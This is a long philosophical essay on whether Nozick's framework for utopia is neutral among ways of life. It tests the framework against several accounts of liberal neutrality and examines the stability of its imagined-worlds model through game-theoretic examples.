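# Is Nozick's Framework for Utopia Neutral Among Ways of Life?

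## What is Nozick's framework for utopia?

The framework for utopia is a proposal in political philosophy for how people with opposed ideas of the good society could live side by side. Anyone may found a community of any kind, join one that will have them, and leave it. Nobody may impose a community's way of life on people who have not chosen it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people who hope for an ideal society have good reason to want this arrangement, whatever their ideal is. He also called it meta-utopia, because it is a setting for trying out utopias. More contentiously, he held that the framework is the same thing as the minimal state, the very small state that libertarians favour.

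The book has three parts. Nozick argues in the first that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and in the second that no state larger than the minimal one is legitimate. The third part, on utopia, is a single chapter of fewer than forty pages. The book won the National Book Award in 1975 and moved libertarianism from the edge of academic political philosophy to its centre. Most of the debate since then has been about Part II, where Nozick attacks his Harvard colleague John Rawls's theory of justice. Bader and Meadowcroft, in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick’s Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, observe that commentators have largely ignored the chapter on utopia. They add that hardly anyone accepts the book's theory as a whole, even among people who share many of its conclusions.

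### The minimal state and the rights behind it

A minimal state protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Nozick concludes that it may not compel some citizens to help others or forbid people anything for their own good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, this leaves police, an army and courts, with taxes to pay for them, and rules out taxes for health care, education or the relief of poverty. The state protects everyone in its territory, including people who pay nothing. Nozick grants that this looks like redistribution, but he spends much of Part I arguing that it is compensation, which the state owes people because it stops them from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods.

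These limits rest on what Nozick calls side constraints. A side constraint is a right that nobody may violate, even to bring about a better result or to reduce the number of violations overall. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning part of a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows is innocent. If the official's goal is to minimise violations of rights, he should punish the man, because one violation would prevent many, but if rights are side constraints, he may not. Nozick's reason is that a society is not a single person who suffers now and gains later, so punishing the man would harm him, in the only life he has, for the benefit of other people.

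Nozick's entitlement theory sets out three principles about what people may own. The principle of acquisition explains how someone can come to own a thing that nobody owned before. The principle of transfer explains how ownership can pass from one person to another, by voluntary exchange or gift and never by theft or fraud. The principle of rectification explains what to do when people have violated the first two. Nozick acknowledges that he doesn't state these principles in detail, but even in outline they imply that the justice of a distribution depends on its history. For example, a society where people traded for their wealth could be just, while another with exactly the same distribution could be unjust because people stole theirs.

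### Why the book has a third part

By the end of Part II, Nozick believes he has shown that the minimal state is the most extensive state anyone may rightfully impose. He concedes that it looks "pale and feeble" beside the hopes of utopian writers, and wonders whether anyone would man a barricade for it. In Part III, he tries to show that the minimal state is inspiring as well as right, and that it preserves whatever is worth keeping in the utopian tradition.

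He wants to do this without relying on the rights he defended earlier. A footnote in the chapter sets aside the moral arguments for individual liberty, and at the close he writes that the argument "starts (and stands) independently" of Parts I and II and reaches the same conclusion by another route. This independence matters because someone who thinks the entitlement theory is false has no reason to accept a minimal state on the strength of Part II. If the utopian argument is independent, such a reader, for instance a socialist, might still accept a minimal state as the best available means to socialism for those who want it.

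The book's history slightly supports the claim. Nozick presented the chapter at a symposium on utopia in 1969, two years before he began his year at Stanford and wrote the other nine chapters, and Bader and Meadowcroft describe the book as a combination of three separate projects. But he rewrote the full manuscript in 1973, and an argument that was first developed separately from a theory of rights can later come to depend on one.

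The chapter opens with a thought experiment in which people can imagine any world they like and move to it. Nozick thinks the closest real-life equivalent is the framework, a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they please. He then gives three arguments for the framework and intends them to support one another.

### Three routes to the framework

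The first route starts from how much people differ. Nozick lists three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the monk Thomas Merton, the baseball player Yogi Berra, Moses, Hugh Hefner and the anarchist Emma Goldman, along with the reader and the reader's parents. He asks whether the best single society for all of them would be rural or urban, luxurious or austere, whether it would have marriage and private property, and whether it would have one religion or several. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everyone, and even more incredible that anyone now knows those answers.

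Nozick allows that there may be an objectively best life for each person, so his argument doesn't depend on values being matters of taste. It requires only that these lives differ too much for one kind of community to be the best home for all of them. Alternatively, several very different lives may tie as best for the same person, with no one community best for living all of them. Either view is enough for his purpose. He has to rule out a third view, that people's best lives differ but a single kind of community could accommodate them all, and his list is less decisive against it than it looks. Three of the people on the list, the Rebbe, Norman Mailer and Allen Ginsberg, had homes in New York when he was writing. Nozick could fairly reply that New York accommodated them by letting each find his own circle, which is the framework on a small scale. But a defender of one large liberal society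 could cite the same fact in support of that view.

Nozick also points out that no utopian author describes a society in which everyone does the same things for the same number of hours each day. He suggests that whatever reasons these writers have for allowing that variety probably also count against having only one kind of community.

The second route requires less disagreement among people than the first. Not all good things can exist together in full, so every community must give up some of one to get more of another. People who value the same things, such as privacy and fellowship, can still weigh them differently, and Nozick sees little reason to expect everyone to settle on one set of trade-offs. If there are many communities, each offering a slightly different mix, people can choose the one closest to their own balance. He expects opponents to call this a smorgasbord, and replies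 that they must prefer a town with one restaurant and one item on its menu.

In the third route, Nozick supposes for the sake of argument that one kind of society is best for everybody, which he denies in the first two. Somebody still has to find out what that society is. One method is a design device, in which people think out the best society and then build it. Nozick considers this hopeless because people are complicated and their dealings with one another are even more so. He asks the reader to imagine cavemen trying to work out the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether the reasons we find this funny also apply to us. The other method is a filter device, a process that generates many candidates and eliminates some. Making a filter requires less knowledge, because people can recognise particular faults without being able to describe the finished thing. In the framework,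 the candidates are communities, and the people who live in them do the filtering by staying, leaving or changing the rules.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, this point about ignorance is the core of the case for the framework. Nozick also makes his most important concession here, in a footnote. He grants that other filtering processes are possible, so the general advantages of filters over designs are not reasons to prefer his filter to others. Someone could accept all three routes as reasons for variety and experiment and still ask why the experiments must be voluntary throughout, and why the body that oversees them may do no more than a minimal state.

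### Which utopians can accept it

Nozick sorts utopians by what they want for everybody else. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into their pattern of community. Missionary utopians want everyone to live in theirs, but would use only persuasion. Existential utopians want their pattern to exist and last so that those who wish to live that way can, without needing everyone else to join. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, because they want converts who have chosen freely, though they will see no special merit in the variety around them. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them, and Nozick dismisses them with the remark that you cannot satisfy everybody, especially people who will be dissatisfied unless somebody else is.

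With this sorting in place, Nozick claims two advantages for the framework over every other description of utopia. The first is that almost every utopian will find it acceptable at some future time. A revolutionary may believe that people are now too corrupt to choose well and that someone must first reform them by force. But even he expects that good people, once they exist, would freely choose his pattern, and he would then have no objection to the framework. This advantage is weaker than it sounds, because a utopian can agree that the framework will be acceptable someday and still oppose it all his life.

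The second advantage Nozick claims is larger: the framework is "compatible with the realization of almost all particular utopian visions", though it guarantees none of them. "Compatible" here means that nobody will forbid the attempt. Nozick accepts that some communities will still fail because too few people want to live in them.

The word "almost" marks two exceptions, both in footnotes. One covers those who make force and domination part of their ideal. The other is the position that a certain pattern of life is best even for corrupt people, that corrupt people will never choose it, that there is no way to get from people as they are to uncorrupted ones, and that someone must therefore impose the pattern for ever. Nozick treats both as marginal. The first exception is broader than his scare quotes around "utopians" suggest, because much depends on what counts as force. For example, if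 a community bars its neighbours from land it holds sacred, whether it is using force against them or defending itself depends on who owns the land.

Communities within Nozick's framework may live in ways that would appal a libertarian. Nozick's examples are communities that interfere with their members for the members' own good, restrict the books that may circulate, or limit sexual behaviour. A state would violate rights by doing any of this, but a community may do it because its members agreed to the rules when they joined. A small communist community may also insist on equal shares and refuse to let any member opt out of them, and Nozick allows that the framework might end up containing no capitalist institutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder case, in which people agree to form something much like a Scandinavian social democracy, with high taxes and extensive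 welfare rights. In every case, nobody may be forced or deceived into joining, and anyone may leave.

Nozick tries to explain why a kibbutz, an Israeli collective settlement, may redistribute among its members with no exemptions, when a state must let its citizens opt out. He settles on the difference between meeting nonconformists face to face every day and merely knowing that they exist somewhere in the country. He adds that the members of a face-to-face community can jointly own the land they live on, whereas the citizens of a nation do not jointly own its territory. The difficulty of arranging exemptions cannot be the whole explanation, since a small community could often arrange them easily. Nor can the explanation be that people have many communities to choose from and few states. Even if nearly everyone turned communist and no other kind of community could survive, he argues, a lone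 dissenter would have no right to an exemption, because dissenters have no right to other people's help in living differently.

That last point brings property back into an argument that was supposed to be independent of Part II. Nozick wants some central authority, chiefly to stop communities from invading one another and to secure each person's right to leave, but he deliberately leaves its details open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, readers have to presume that the framework enforces the minimal state's norms of personal freedom, property and contract, except for rights that people give up when they join a community.

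The objection is that a framework with these rules is already a libertarian society, so it cannot be common ground for people who reject libertarianism. It permits almost every way of life, but its terms suit communities that need only willing members and land they have bought. Communities that need control over a territory, their membership, or what outsiders do nearby may be legal under the framework but still find it very hard to last.

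## What would it mean for a framework to be neutral?

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "neutral" means, and philosophers have used the word in several senses. Gaus remarks in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* that most of them know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what "it" is. The term comes from a debate about liberal states, in which Rawls and other liberals argued that a state should not take sides between conceptions of the good, which are views about what makes a life worth living. Arneson, who rejects neutrality, explains in *Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy* (2003) that its supporters see it as religious tolerance extended to every dispute about how to live.

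Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes three meanings of neutrality: a state can be neutral in its intentions, in the policy it adopts or in the policy's effects. A weaker test requires only that the policy leave a way of life legal.

Three imaginary groups show how much the results of these tests can differ. Twenty monks want to live by a strict rule on a farm they have bought. A hundred families want to pool their earnings and divide them equally. A herding people want to keep living in a valley without roads, because their migrations and rites depend on the whole valley being undisturbed. The herders hold most of the valley, but outsiders hold a strip along the river and want to build a road on it.

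### Four tests

The weakest test, which Nozick calls compatibility, is whether a framework permits people to live in the way in question. Nozick's framework clearly permits the monks and the families to live as they want. The herders are a harder case, because the answer depends on how one describes their way of life. The framework permits them to herd, migrate and worship, but if their way of life includes living in a valley where nobody may build a road, the framework forbids it, since they could secure it only by using force against people building on their own land.

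Permission can also be worth very little. Patten imagines a local authority that opens a public field to any group that wants to play a team sport there. The many people in the town who want to play softball can now play, but so few want to play cricket that they will never have enough players for a game, even though they have the same permission.

Neutrality of justification is a stricter test. A framework passes if people can defend its rules without claiming that one way of life is better than another. Most liberals who call themselves neutral mean this. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, takes the idea from Joseph Raz, who called it the "exclusion of ideals". Under this principle, a government may do things that help some ways of life more than others, but it may not do them for that reason. Kymlicka argues that Rawls must have meant this kind of neutrality,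 and he attributes the same view to Nozick. The framework seems to pass for all three groups. When it protects the owners of the river strip, the justification is that they own the land, which implies nothing about whether roads are better than migrations.

However, some very partisan policies also pass this test. Patten, developing a point of Arneson's, gives the example of a legislature that makes the majority's religion the official one. The legislators don't know whether the religion is true. They adopt the policy only because they expect the state to have more authority if citizens associate it with a church that most of them attend. Their justification is neutral, but the policy clearly favors one religion over others.

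For this reason Patten proposes a third test, neutrality of treatment, under which the state's policies must be equally accommodating to rival ways of life, whatever then happens to them. In his analogy, a philanthropist with two good projects to fund can give each the same amount of money, or give whatever amounts would make them equally successful. Neutrality of treatment is like giving the same amount. A state would violate it by taxing the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in another at 25 per cent, even if the difference changed nobody's behaviour and no official thought either way of life superior.

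Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people neutrally. It can make general rules and leave the rest to individuals and markets. It can provide things that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service. Or it can help each group in a different but comparable way, for example by building a skating rink for some residents and a skateboard park for others. Nozick's framework relies almost entirely on the first. The same rules of property and contract apply to the monks, the families, the herders and the owners of the strip, so on Patten's account there is a good case that the framework treats them alike.

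The herders could fairly dispute this. The police will remove strangers who walk into the monks' cloister, but they will also remove herders who sit down in front of the bulldozers. The same rule gives the monks what their life requires and takes it away from the herders. With taxes or grants, it is easy to measure whether the state has given two groups the same, but it is much less clear how to measure this for a system of property. The two groups get equal treatment if we count rules, but not if we ask whether each can protect what it most needs to protect. Patten's third strategy suggests giving the herders a right over the landscape comparable to the monks' right over their cloister, but a minimal state can't grant this unless the herders already own such a right.

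Finally, a framework has neutrality of effect if it leaves ways of life equally easy to sustain and equally likely to attract followers. Patten calls these realizability and popularity. Almost nobody thinks a state has a general duty to equalise them. Kymlicka gives two reasons why Rawls could not have thought so, both of them results that liberals defend. First, freedom of speech and association let people compare ways of life and abandon the ones they find worthless. Second, if everyone has an equal share of resources, people with a taste for champagne will get less satisfaction from their share than people with a taste for beer.

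The idea survives in narrower forms. Patten, in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures*, notes that some people find it obvious that treating citizens equally means ensuring that their cultures survive and succeed equally. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, defends an account in which neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions.

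Nozick's framework clearly fails this test. The monks need a few recruits in each generation. The families need their highest earners to stay, even though those earners could keep more money by leaving. The herders need every owner in the valley to refrain from ever building, so a single refusal is enough to defeat them. Kymlicka's first reason for accepting unequal effects doesn't cover the herders' case. He describes a competition in which people lose out if they can't persuade others of the value of their way of life, but the herders could lose theirs even if they all remained devoted to it and the owners of the strip admired it.

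### No social world without loss

Even so, unequal effects alone don't count against Nozick's framework, because every alternative has them too. Rawls took this point from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who held that there is no social world without loss. Any society's institutions will be inhospitable to some ways of life, including some worth living. In the valley, no rule could give both the herders and the owners of the strip what they want. A ban on the road would save the herders but stop the owners from building what they had hoped to build beside it.

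Rawls did not think this made his own theory unfair. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls, 1988) tries to correct several misunderstandings, including the idea that a liberal conception of justice must be "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". The word "arbitrarily" matters here. If some ways of life must lose under any arrangement, the useful complaint against a particular arrangement is that they lose for a bad reason, or that the same kind loses every time.

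Thomas Nagel made a complaint of the second kind in 1973, in a review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls derives his principles from an imaginary choice he calls the original position. Zuckert (1985) explains in *Liberalism and Nihilism* that the people making this choice know nothing about their talents, social class or even their own conceptions of the good. They therefore try to secure as much as they can of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, on the assumption that these are useful whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls believed this did not commit him to any particular view of the good life, but Zuckert reports that this claim has been "hotly debated".

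Nagel denied this, arguing that the original position presupposes an individualistic view on which the best anyone can hope for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path" without interfering with the rights of others. Money and liberty are very useful for pursuing one's own plans, but less useful to someone who believes that people can live well only in a certain kind of society, because he also needs other people to live in a certain way.

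Kymlicka thinks that charges of individualism like this one misread liberal theory, and for many communities he has a good case. People don't have to spend primary goods on themselves. The monks can give their income to the monastery, and the families can put theirs into the common fund. But the reply works less well for the herders. A larger share of income might let them buy the strip, if its owners are willing to sell. Otherwise, they need a say over what other people do, which no share of private goods includes. Nagel's charge was against Rawls, but it applies at least as strongly to Nozick, whose framework gives individuals rights over themselves and their holdings and leaves them to arrange everything else by agreement.

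Patten answers Nagel differently. He distinguishes theories that put neutrality upstream, as the standpoint from which all other principles follow, from theories that put it downstream, as a policy that follows from some other value. A country might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden, and nobody would think its neutrality was fake because the motive was partial. Patten bases his own account on a fair opportunity for self-determination, which he admits is a particular, non-neutral value. Nagel's charge is no objection to a theory of this kind. But the theory has less to offer people who reject its underlying value, and Patten accepts that the state owes no neutrality to ways of life hostile to the self-determination of others.

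### Nozick's own answer

In Part III, Nozick claims compatibility for his framework but not neutrality of effect. His critics mostly apply the two tests that fall between these in ambition, asking whether the framework treats ways of life alike and whether its justification is as impartial as it looks. They also apply half of the test of effect, asking how hard the framework makes it to sustain certain kinds of community.

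Nozick discusses neutrality most directly in a short passage near the end of Part II called "The Nonneutral State". He imagines someone objecting that the minimal state is not neutral among its citizens. It enforces contracts and forbids theft, and people end up with very different holdings as a result, though some of their positions might be reversed under other rules. On this objection, if some people would benefit from seizing others' property, a state that stops them seems to take the owners' side.

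Nozick replies with an analogy. Suppose that some men are potential rapists and no women are. A law against rape would then benefit the two sexes unequally, but it would be absurd for potential rapists to complain that the law was sexist. The law has an independent justification, since people have a right to control their own bodies and to be secure against force. Nozick concludes that a rule with unequal benefits can still be neutral if it has an independent justification and the state adopted it or keeps it for roughly that reason, not for the sake of the unequal benefits. He asks in a parenthesis, but does not answer, what to think of a justifiable rule that people actually support because they gain from it, as many defenders of property do.

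The passage concerns neutrality among citizens, but Nozick could give the same reply to a complaint about ways of life, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks unequal effects are enough to prove bias. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a post on the group blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, offers a more recent version. It argues that a law can be non-neutral in its content and still acceptable if it is publicly justified. This standard is more demanding than Nozick's because the law must be justified to the people who live under it, whereas Nozick requires only that a sound justification exist, whether or not the losers have any reason to accept it.

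The difference matters when we move from rape to property. The rape analogy is persuasive because nearly everyone already accepts the right it depends on. In the valley, the right itself is in dispute. The herders may say that their ancestors used the whole valley in common, and that no outsider could have come to own part of it without their consent. If the owners' title is good, the police who clear the herders from the road are no more taking sides than when they arrest a rapist. But if it is bad, the police are helping to take the valley from the people it belongs to, even though they do the same thing and the same people gain and lose. So we can't tell whether the state is neutral by Nozick's standard until we know who is entitled to the land.

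Nozick more or less says this himself. "To claim that a prohibition or rule is nonneutral presupposes that it is unfair," he writes, and he insists that anyone who makes the claim must address whether the rules are independently justifiable. But if critics must show that the framework's rules are unjust before calling it non-neutral, Nozick must likewise show that they are just before calling it neutral. Part III was supposed to give people who disagree with him about justice a reason to accept the minimal state anyway, but neutrality in this sense is not a separate merit that might win them over. A socialist who rejects the entitlement theory will think the rules of property unfair, and by Nozick's own definition she is then free to call them non-neutral.

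John Stuart Mill's liberalism has faced a similar criticism. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, the philosopher Charles Larmore grants that Mill's rules about when the law may interfere are neutral between ways of life. But he objects that Mill's defence of those rules is not neutral, because it depends on the value of individuality, which many reasonable people dispute. Unlike Mill, Nozick appeals to rights and not to an ideal of how to live, so he can say that his defence doesn't rank the monks above the herders. But his defence still depends on a premise that many of the people he is addressing reject.

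Nozick has one way to justify the framework's rules without relying on Part II. Instead of a theory of rights, he could offer Part III's arguments from human differences, trade-offs and ignorance, none of which assumes that the owners of the strip are entitled to it. If these arguments justify the rules, the framework is neutral by his own standard, and he has kept his promise to argue independently. But they would have to justify these particular rules, including the ones that let the road through, and not just variety and experiment in general.

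## Can the framework be derived without assuming libertarian rights?

Nozick's best candidate for a justification that doesn't assume libertarian rights is the thought experiment at the start of *A Framework for Utopia*, the only chapter of Part III. He begins with the idea that utopia is the best of all possible worlds and asks for whom it should be best. He answers that it should be the best imaginable world for each person in it. He then looks for a way to test whether a world meets this standard without deciding what is good.

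### Worlds that anyone may leave

You imagine a world, and it comes into existence with you in it. You choose who else lives there, including people who have never existed. But every rational inhabitant has the same power as you, so each can stay in your world or imagine another and move to it. If some of them leave, your world continues without them, and you can leave it too. The people in each new world can do the same.

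Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other such world they can imagine. He calls a world an "east-berlin" if it stops some of its rational inhabitants from moving to some of the associations they can imagine. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that he would rather belong to and that he believes would last. Members of a stable association therefore seem to have what Nozick was looking for, a world that each of them considers the best, though different people may have different best worlds.

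Nozick rules out imagined worlds whose description entails that their inhabitants want to live there. Otherwise, you could imagine a world of people who want above all to be your slaves.

Nozick's simplest result is that nobody can create a stable association in which they are an absolute monarch exploiting everyone else. The others could imagine the same world without the monarch, and they would move to it. The same reasoning applies to any number of exploiters. In general, an association is unstable if some of its members would all be better off in an association consisting only of themselves. Nozick gets this result without claiming that exploitation is wrong. He relies on the power to leave, which he gave everyone at the outset.

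Game theorists study a similar idea called the core. Suppose the members of a group divide what they produce together. A coalition of members blocks a division if each of them could be better off by working and sharing only with one another. The core consists of the divisions that no coalition blocks. Nozick expected economists' theorems about the core to have close counterparts in his model, but he warned that his model is more complicated than the cases economists had studied and that their results don't carry over directly.

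### Does everyone receive what they contribute?

Nozick argues that in every stable association in his model, each person receives his marginal contribution, the difference his presence makes to the others. A person can't receive more, because no association would admit him if it had to give him more than he contributes. He won't receive less, because another association that valued him equally could offer slightly more, and a third could outbid that one. Since he can imagine any number of these associations, they can't collude to keep their offers low. Nozick compares them to firms competing for a worker. He calls the argument intuitive and doesn't offer a proof.

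If the argument worked, it would help Nozick a good deal. He would have derived payment by contribution, which looks like the outcome of a free market, from only the freedom to leave.

A stable association can't always give each member their marginal contribution. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each produce nothing alone, any two of them can produce 60 together, and all three can produce 120. Equal shares of 40 are stable, because any two who left would have 60 between them instead of 80. But each person's marginal contribution is 60, the difference between the 120 that all three produce and the 60 that the other two could produce without that person. Giving everyone 60 would take 180, and the three produce only 120.

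The upper limit in Nozick's argument still holds. If Ann took more than 60, Ben and Cara would have less than 60 between them and would do better without her. But the bidding argument fails because it treats one person as a newcomer and everyone else as already settled. Ann could get 60 if Ben and Cara were content with 30 each, but they could each demand 60 elsewhere.

Nozick's claim holds in some cases. If each of the three people adds 40 regardless of who else is present, their marginal contributions add up to the group's total of 120, and the only stable division gives each person 40. But these people gain nothing by working together. In a very large competitive market, people can gain from trade and still receive roughly what they contribute, because no single departure makes much difference to anyone else. Neither the twenty monks' farm nor most of the communities Nozick has in mind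 is a market of that size.

Nozick himself qualifies the claim. If everyone in a world accepts another principle of distribution, such as equal shares, they receive what they are due under it. They must be unanimous, because any dissenter would move to a world of people who shared his own principle. Nozick admits that a principle everyone accepts might still be "quite atrocious".

Nozick also distinguishes what the others give up for a member from what the member gets. Someone may value the company of friends a great deal, though the friends give up nothing to provide it. For this reason, he thinks, nobody would choose to live among inferiors who couldn't manage without her, and stable associations would bring together people with different talents who enjoy one another's. A person might stay in one even though another association would give up more to have him. This is a more attractive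 picture of community life than competition between firms, but it means that we can no longer use the market analogy to work out how well off the members will be.

### When no group lasts

Nozick asks whether there are any stable associations, but he doesn't manage to show that there are. Suppose any two of Ann, Ben and Cara can still produce 60, but all three together also produce only 60. If they take 20 each, Ann and Ben can leave and take 30 each. Cara can then offer Ann 35 and keep 25, after which Ben can make a better offer to one of them, and so on.

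No division of the 60 avoids this. A pair gains by leaving unless its members already have at least 60 between them. Adding up the shares of all three pairs counts everyone twice, so the total must be at least half of 180, which is 90. They have only 60, so the core is empty.

Nozick notes in a footnote that overlapping groups like these might become so entangled that everyone stays put. His definition of stability may count the three as stable with 20 each. Ann and Ben would both prefer 30, but if they expect Cara to break up their partnership, they don't believe it would last. However, such a stable association is no longer the best world its members can imagine. They all stay only because they think a better one would fall apart.

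Making stability depend on which other associations would last also makes the definition circular. Suppose the three can choose only among these divisions:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division X | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Division Y | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Division Z | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Ben and Cara would leave X for Y, Cara and Ann would leave Y for Z, and Ann and Ben would leave Z for X. If they correctly judge which divisions will last, X is stable exactly when Y is not, Y exactly when Z is not, and Z exactly when X is not. No labeling of the three divisions as stable or unstable satisfies all three conditions.

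Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Companion* he edited with Meadowcroft, considers the circularity harmless. He argues that we can spell out the condition for one world by referring to others, though not always in a finite number of steps. But here the steps cycle endlessly through the same three divisions, so we never learn whether any is stable. Nozick, however, wrote that "this circular explanation of 'stability' won't do", and he didn't find a replacement that satisfied him.

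In a further example of his, a community of *n* members has a total utility of *n*² and shares it equally, so each of ten members gets 10 and each of eleven gets 11. People will therefore keep leaving every community for a larger one, and no finite community is stable. Here too, members cannot all receive their marginal contributions. The tenth member raises the total from 81 to 100 and so contributes 19, but giving all ten members 19 would take 190. In the real world, growth would stop when the community had absorbed everybody, and it would then be stable but without the variety that Nozick hoped for.

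Economists have since studied this question as hedonic coalition formation. "Hedonic" means that each person cares only about which group she belongs to, not how everyone else is grouped. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) traces the search for conditions that guarantee stable groupings to Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez and to Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002).

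The search is necessary because stability can fail even when there is nothing to divide. Suppose that Ann most wants to share a house with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Each would rather live with either of the others than alone, and a house has room for only two. Whichever two move in together, one of them will prefer the person left out, who would agree to share a house rather than live alone, so no pairing is stable.

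One condition that guarantees stability is that every set of people contains a group whose members all prefer it to any other group they could form within the set. Once such a group forms, none of its members will want to leave, and the remaining people can sort themselves in the same way. This is close to what Nozick calls a "mutually maximally appreciative" group. He asks whether there would be one for everybody, and the example of the three housemates shows that there might not be.

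Later work also supports Nozick's suggestion that a group might stay together if its members share a principle of distribution. *Solidarity to achieve stability* (2023) proves that a rule for sharing a group's resources prevents cycles like the housemates' if and only if it satisfies solidarity. Roughly, this means that when the group changes, the members who stay either all gain or all lose. Equal division has this property. If any two people can produce 60 and a third adds nothing, Ann and Ben can take 30 each, and Cara can't tempt Ann away with 35 because the two of them would also have to split their 60 equally. Ann and Ben's partnership lasts, but it leaves Cara with nothing, and in a real village she could not imagine new partners into existence as she could in Nozick's model.

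Even where a stable grouping exists, people may have trouble finding it. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* reports that Ballester proved the problem of detecting one to be NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of people grows. None of this counts against letting people move, but Nozick can't justify the framework simply by saying that free movement leads to stable associations, because sometimes none exist.

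### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick lists four ways real communities differ from the worlds in his model. We can't create the companions we want, so a community may fail for lack of members. Real communities interfere with one another, whereas associations in the model affect each other only by drawing members away. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

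Nozick says that if we can't satisfy all the conditions of the model, satisfying as many as possible might turn out worse than deliberately violating some to compensate for those we can't satisfy. For example, letting a community change its rules whenever it likes does no harm in the model, because anyone who objects can leave without losing anything. Where people would lose their homes by leaving, it might be better to restrict such changes. Nozick therefore rests his case for the framework on his three routes to it, though he says that even these don't establish it.

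He omits another difference between the model and the real world. In the model, people who leave take nothing from anyone, because each new world comes with whatever land and goods its creator imagines, so nobody has to ask who owns what. In a real economy, as Nozick's account of the core makes clear, members of a coalition can improve their position only by rearranging "their own assets", so what they could achieve by leaving depends on what the law counts as theirs.

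Suppose again that all three people can produce 120 by farming a field, and that any two can produce 60. Cara proposes to take 100 and give the others 10 each. If anyone may use the field, Ann and Ben will leave and produce 60 for themselves. But if the field belongs to Cara, they can produce nothing without her, and her proposal is stable. The three have the same skills and the same freedom to leave in both cases. Whether Cara's proposal is stable depends on the rules of property, which the model doesn't supply.

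### Three ways to read the argument

Nozick never quite explains how the model is supposed to support the minimal state. Bader distinguishes three possible arguments and concludes that none of them does what Nozick needs.

One argument is that if the minimal state is the real-world counterpart of the model, and the communities that form within it inspire their members, then the state itself may be inspiring. Bader replies that it is easy to see why a commune would inspire its members, but harder to see why the surrounding framework should, especially if they dislike variety. Many more extensive states also let people experiment with ways of living, so the argument doesn't single out the minimal state. At most, it answers the complaint that the minimal state is pale and feeble, for people who have other reasons to accept that state.

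Bader finds more promise in the idea that the minimal state is common ground. He argues that any state that does more than the minimum rules out some kinds of community, and somebody might want to live in one of those. The minimal state is therefore the most extensive state under which everyone could belong to the community they like best, whatever they want. A larger state could achieve this only if nobody happened to want what it ruled out. For example, a state that forbids communal ownership might have no dissatisfied citizens if all of them wanted private property, but then the ban would be unnecessary. Bader takes this to support Nozick's claim that utopians can accept the framework sooner or later. His argument counts only people's preferences about their own community, because he thinks only these could be satisfied for everyone at once.

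This argument shows less about taxation than it seems to. Suppose a state taxes every community to help people move from one to another. The tax takes resources that a community might have used to live as it wished, but so does a tax that pays for police. A community of pacifists that has to help pay for armed police also has to give up part of its ideal. To say that only the tax for moving grants restricts communities, we would first have to know which resources belonged to them.

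The argument also assumes that whether a society is a utopia depends on what its inhabitants think of it. Someone who believes in an objectively right way to live could object that the contented members of a bad community are not in utopia. Bader replies that on this view "utopia" is just a label for whatever one's theory of value recommends. He adds that even a believer in objective standards should want people to recognise the best society as the best, and that the argument still works if we require this recognition. The requirement is reasonable for a finished utopia, but a believer in objective standards may still think that a larger state is needed to reach it.

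On the remaining reading, the framework is the best means of getting people into the communities they judge best, or of finding out which communities are best. Bader points out that this is an empirical claim, which may be true in some circumstances and false in others. People may stay in a community they don't think best because moving is too expensive or because they can't coordinate with others who would also like to leave. They may also wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or lack the willpower to go. A larger state might do more about these obstacles than a minimal one, for example by lowering the cost of moving. It might also pay people to try new ways of living if too few were doing so, whereas Nozick's framework leaves people free to stagnate.

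Treating the framework as a means also undermines the rights that Nozick wants it to protect. Suppose forty people love their remote village, but it will fail without its only doctor, who would rather live in a city. Forcing her to stay would leave forty people in the community they like best and only one person outside it. If the goal is to get as close to utopia as possible, forcing her seems justified, but a side constraint forbids it. As Bader says, an argument from good results can't yield side constraints, because a better result could always outweigh them.

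### What the argument leaves open

The common-ground argument gives a reason not to go beyond the minimal state, but no reason to have a state that large. A smaller state or none might do just as well. Chandran Kukathas draws roughly this conclusion in another chapter of the *Companion*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that people could sort themselves into communities without any state, and that even a minimal state aims to suppress the pursuit of different ideals.

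Bader finds several other gaps. Nozick wants the central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but the argument includes no account of property and so gives no way to determine whose assets they are. More alarmingly, it doesn't rule out killing. A framework passes the test if everybody in it belongs to a community they wouldn't leave for another. Since the test counts only the living, one way to pass is to kill the people who are dissatisfied.

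The test also permits people to be forced into communities they then come to like. If a sect kidnaps or brainwashes someone, and she later prefers the sect to any other life, her membership counts as utopian. Bader argues that these problems arise because the test considers only whether people's communities match their preferences at a given time, not how the match came about. This is awkward for Nozick, whose own theory of property judges holdings by how people acquired them.

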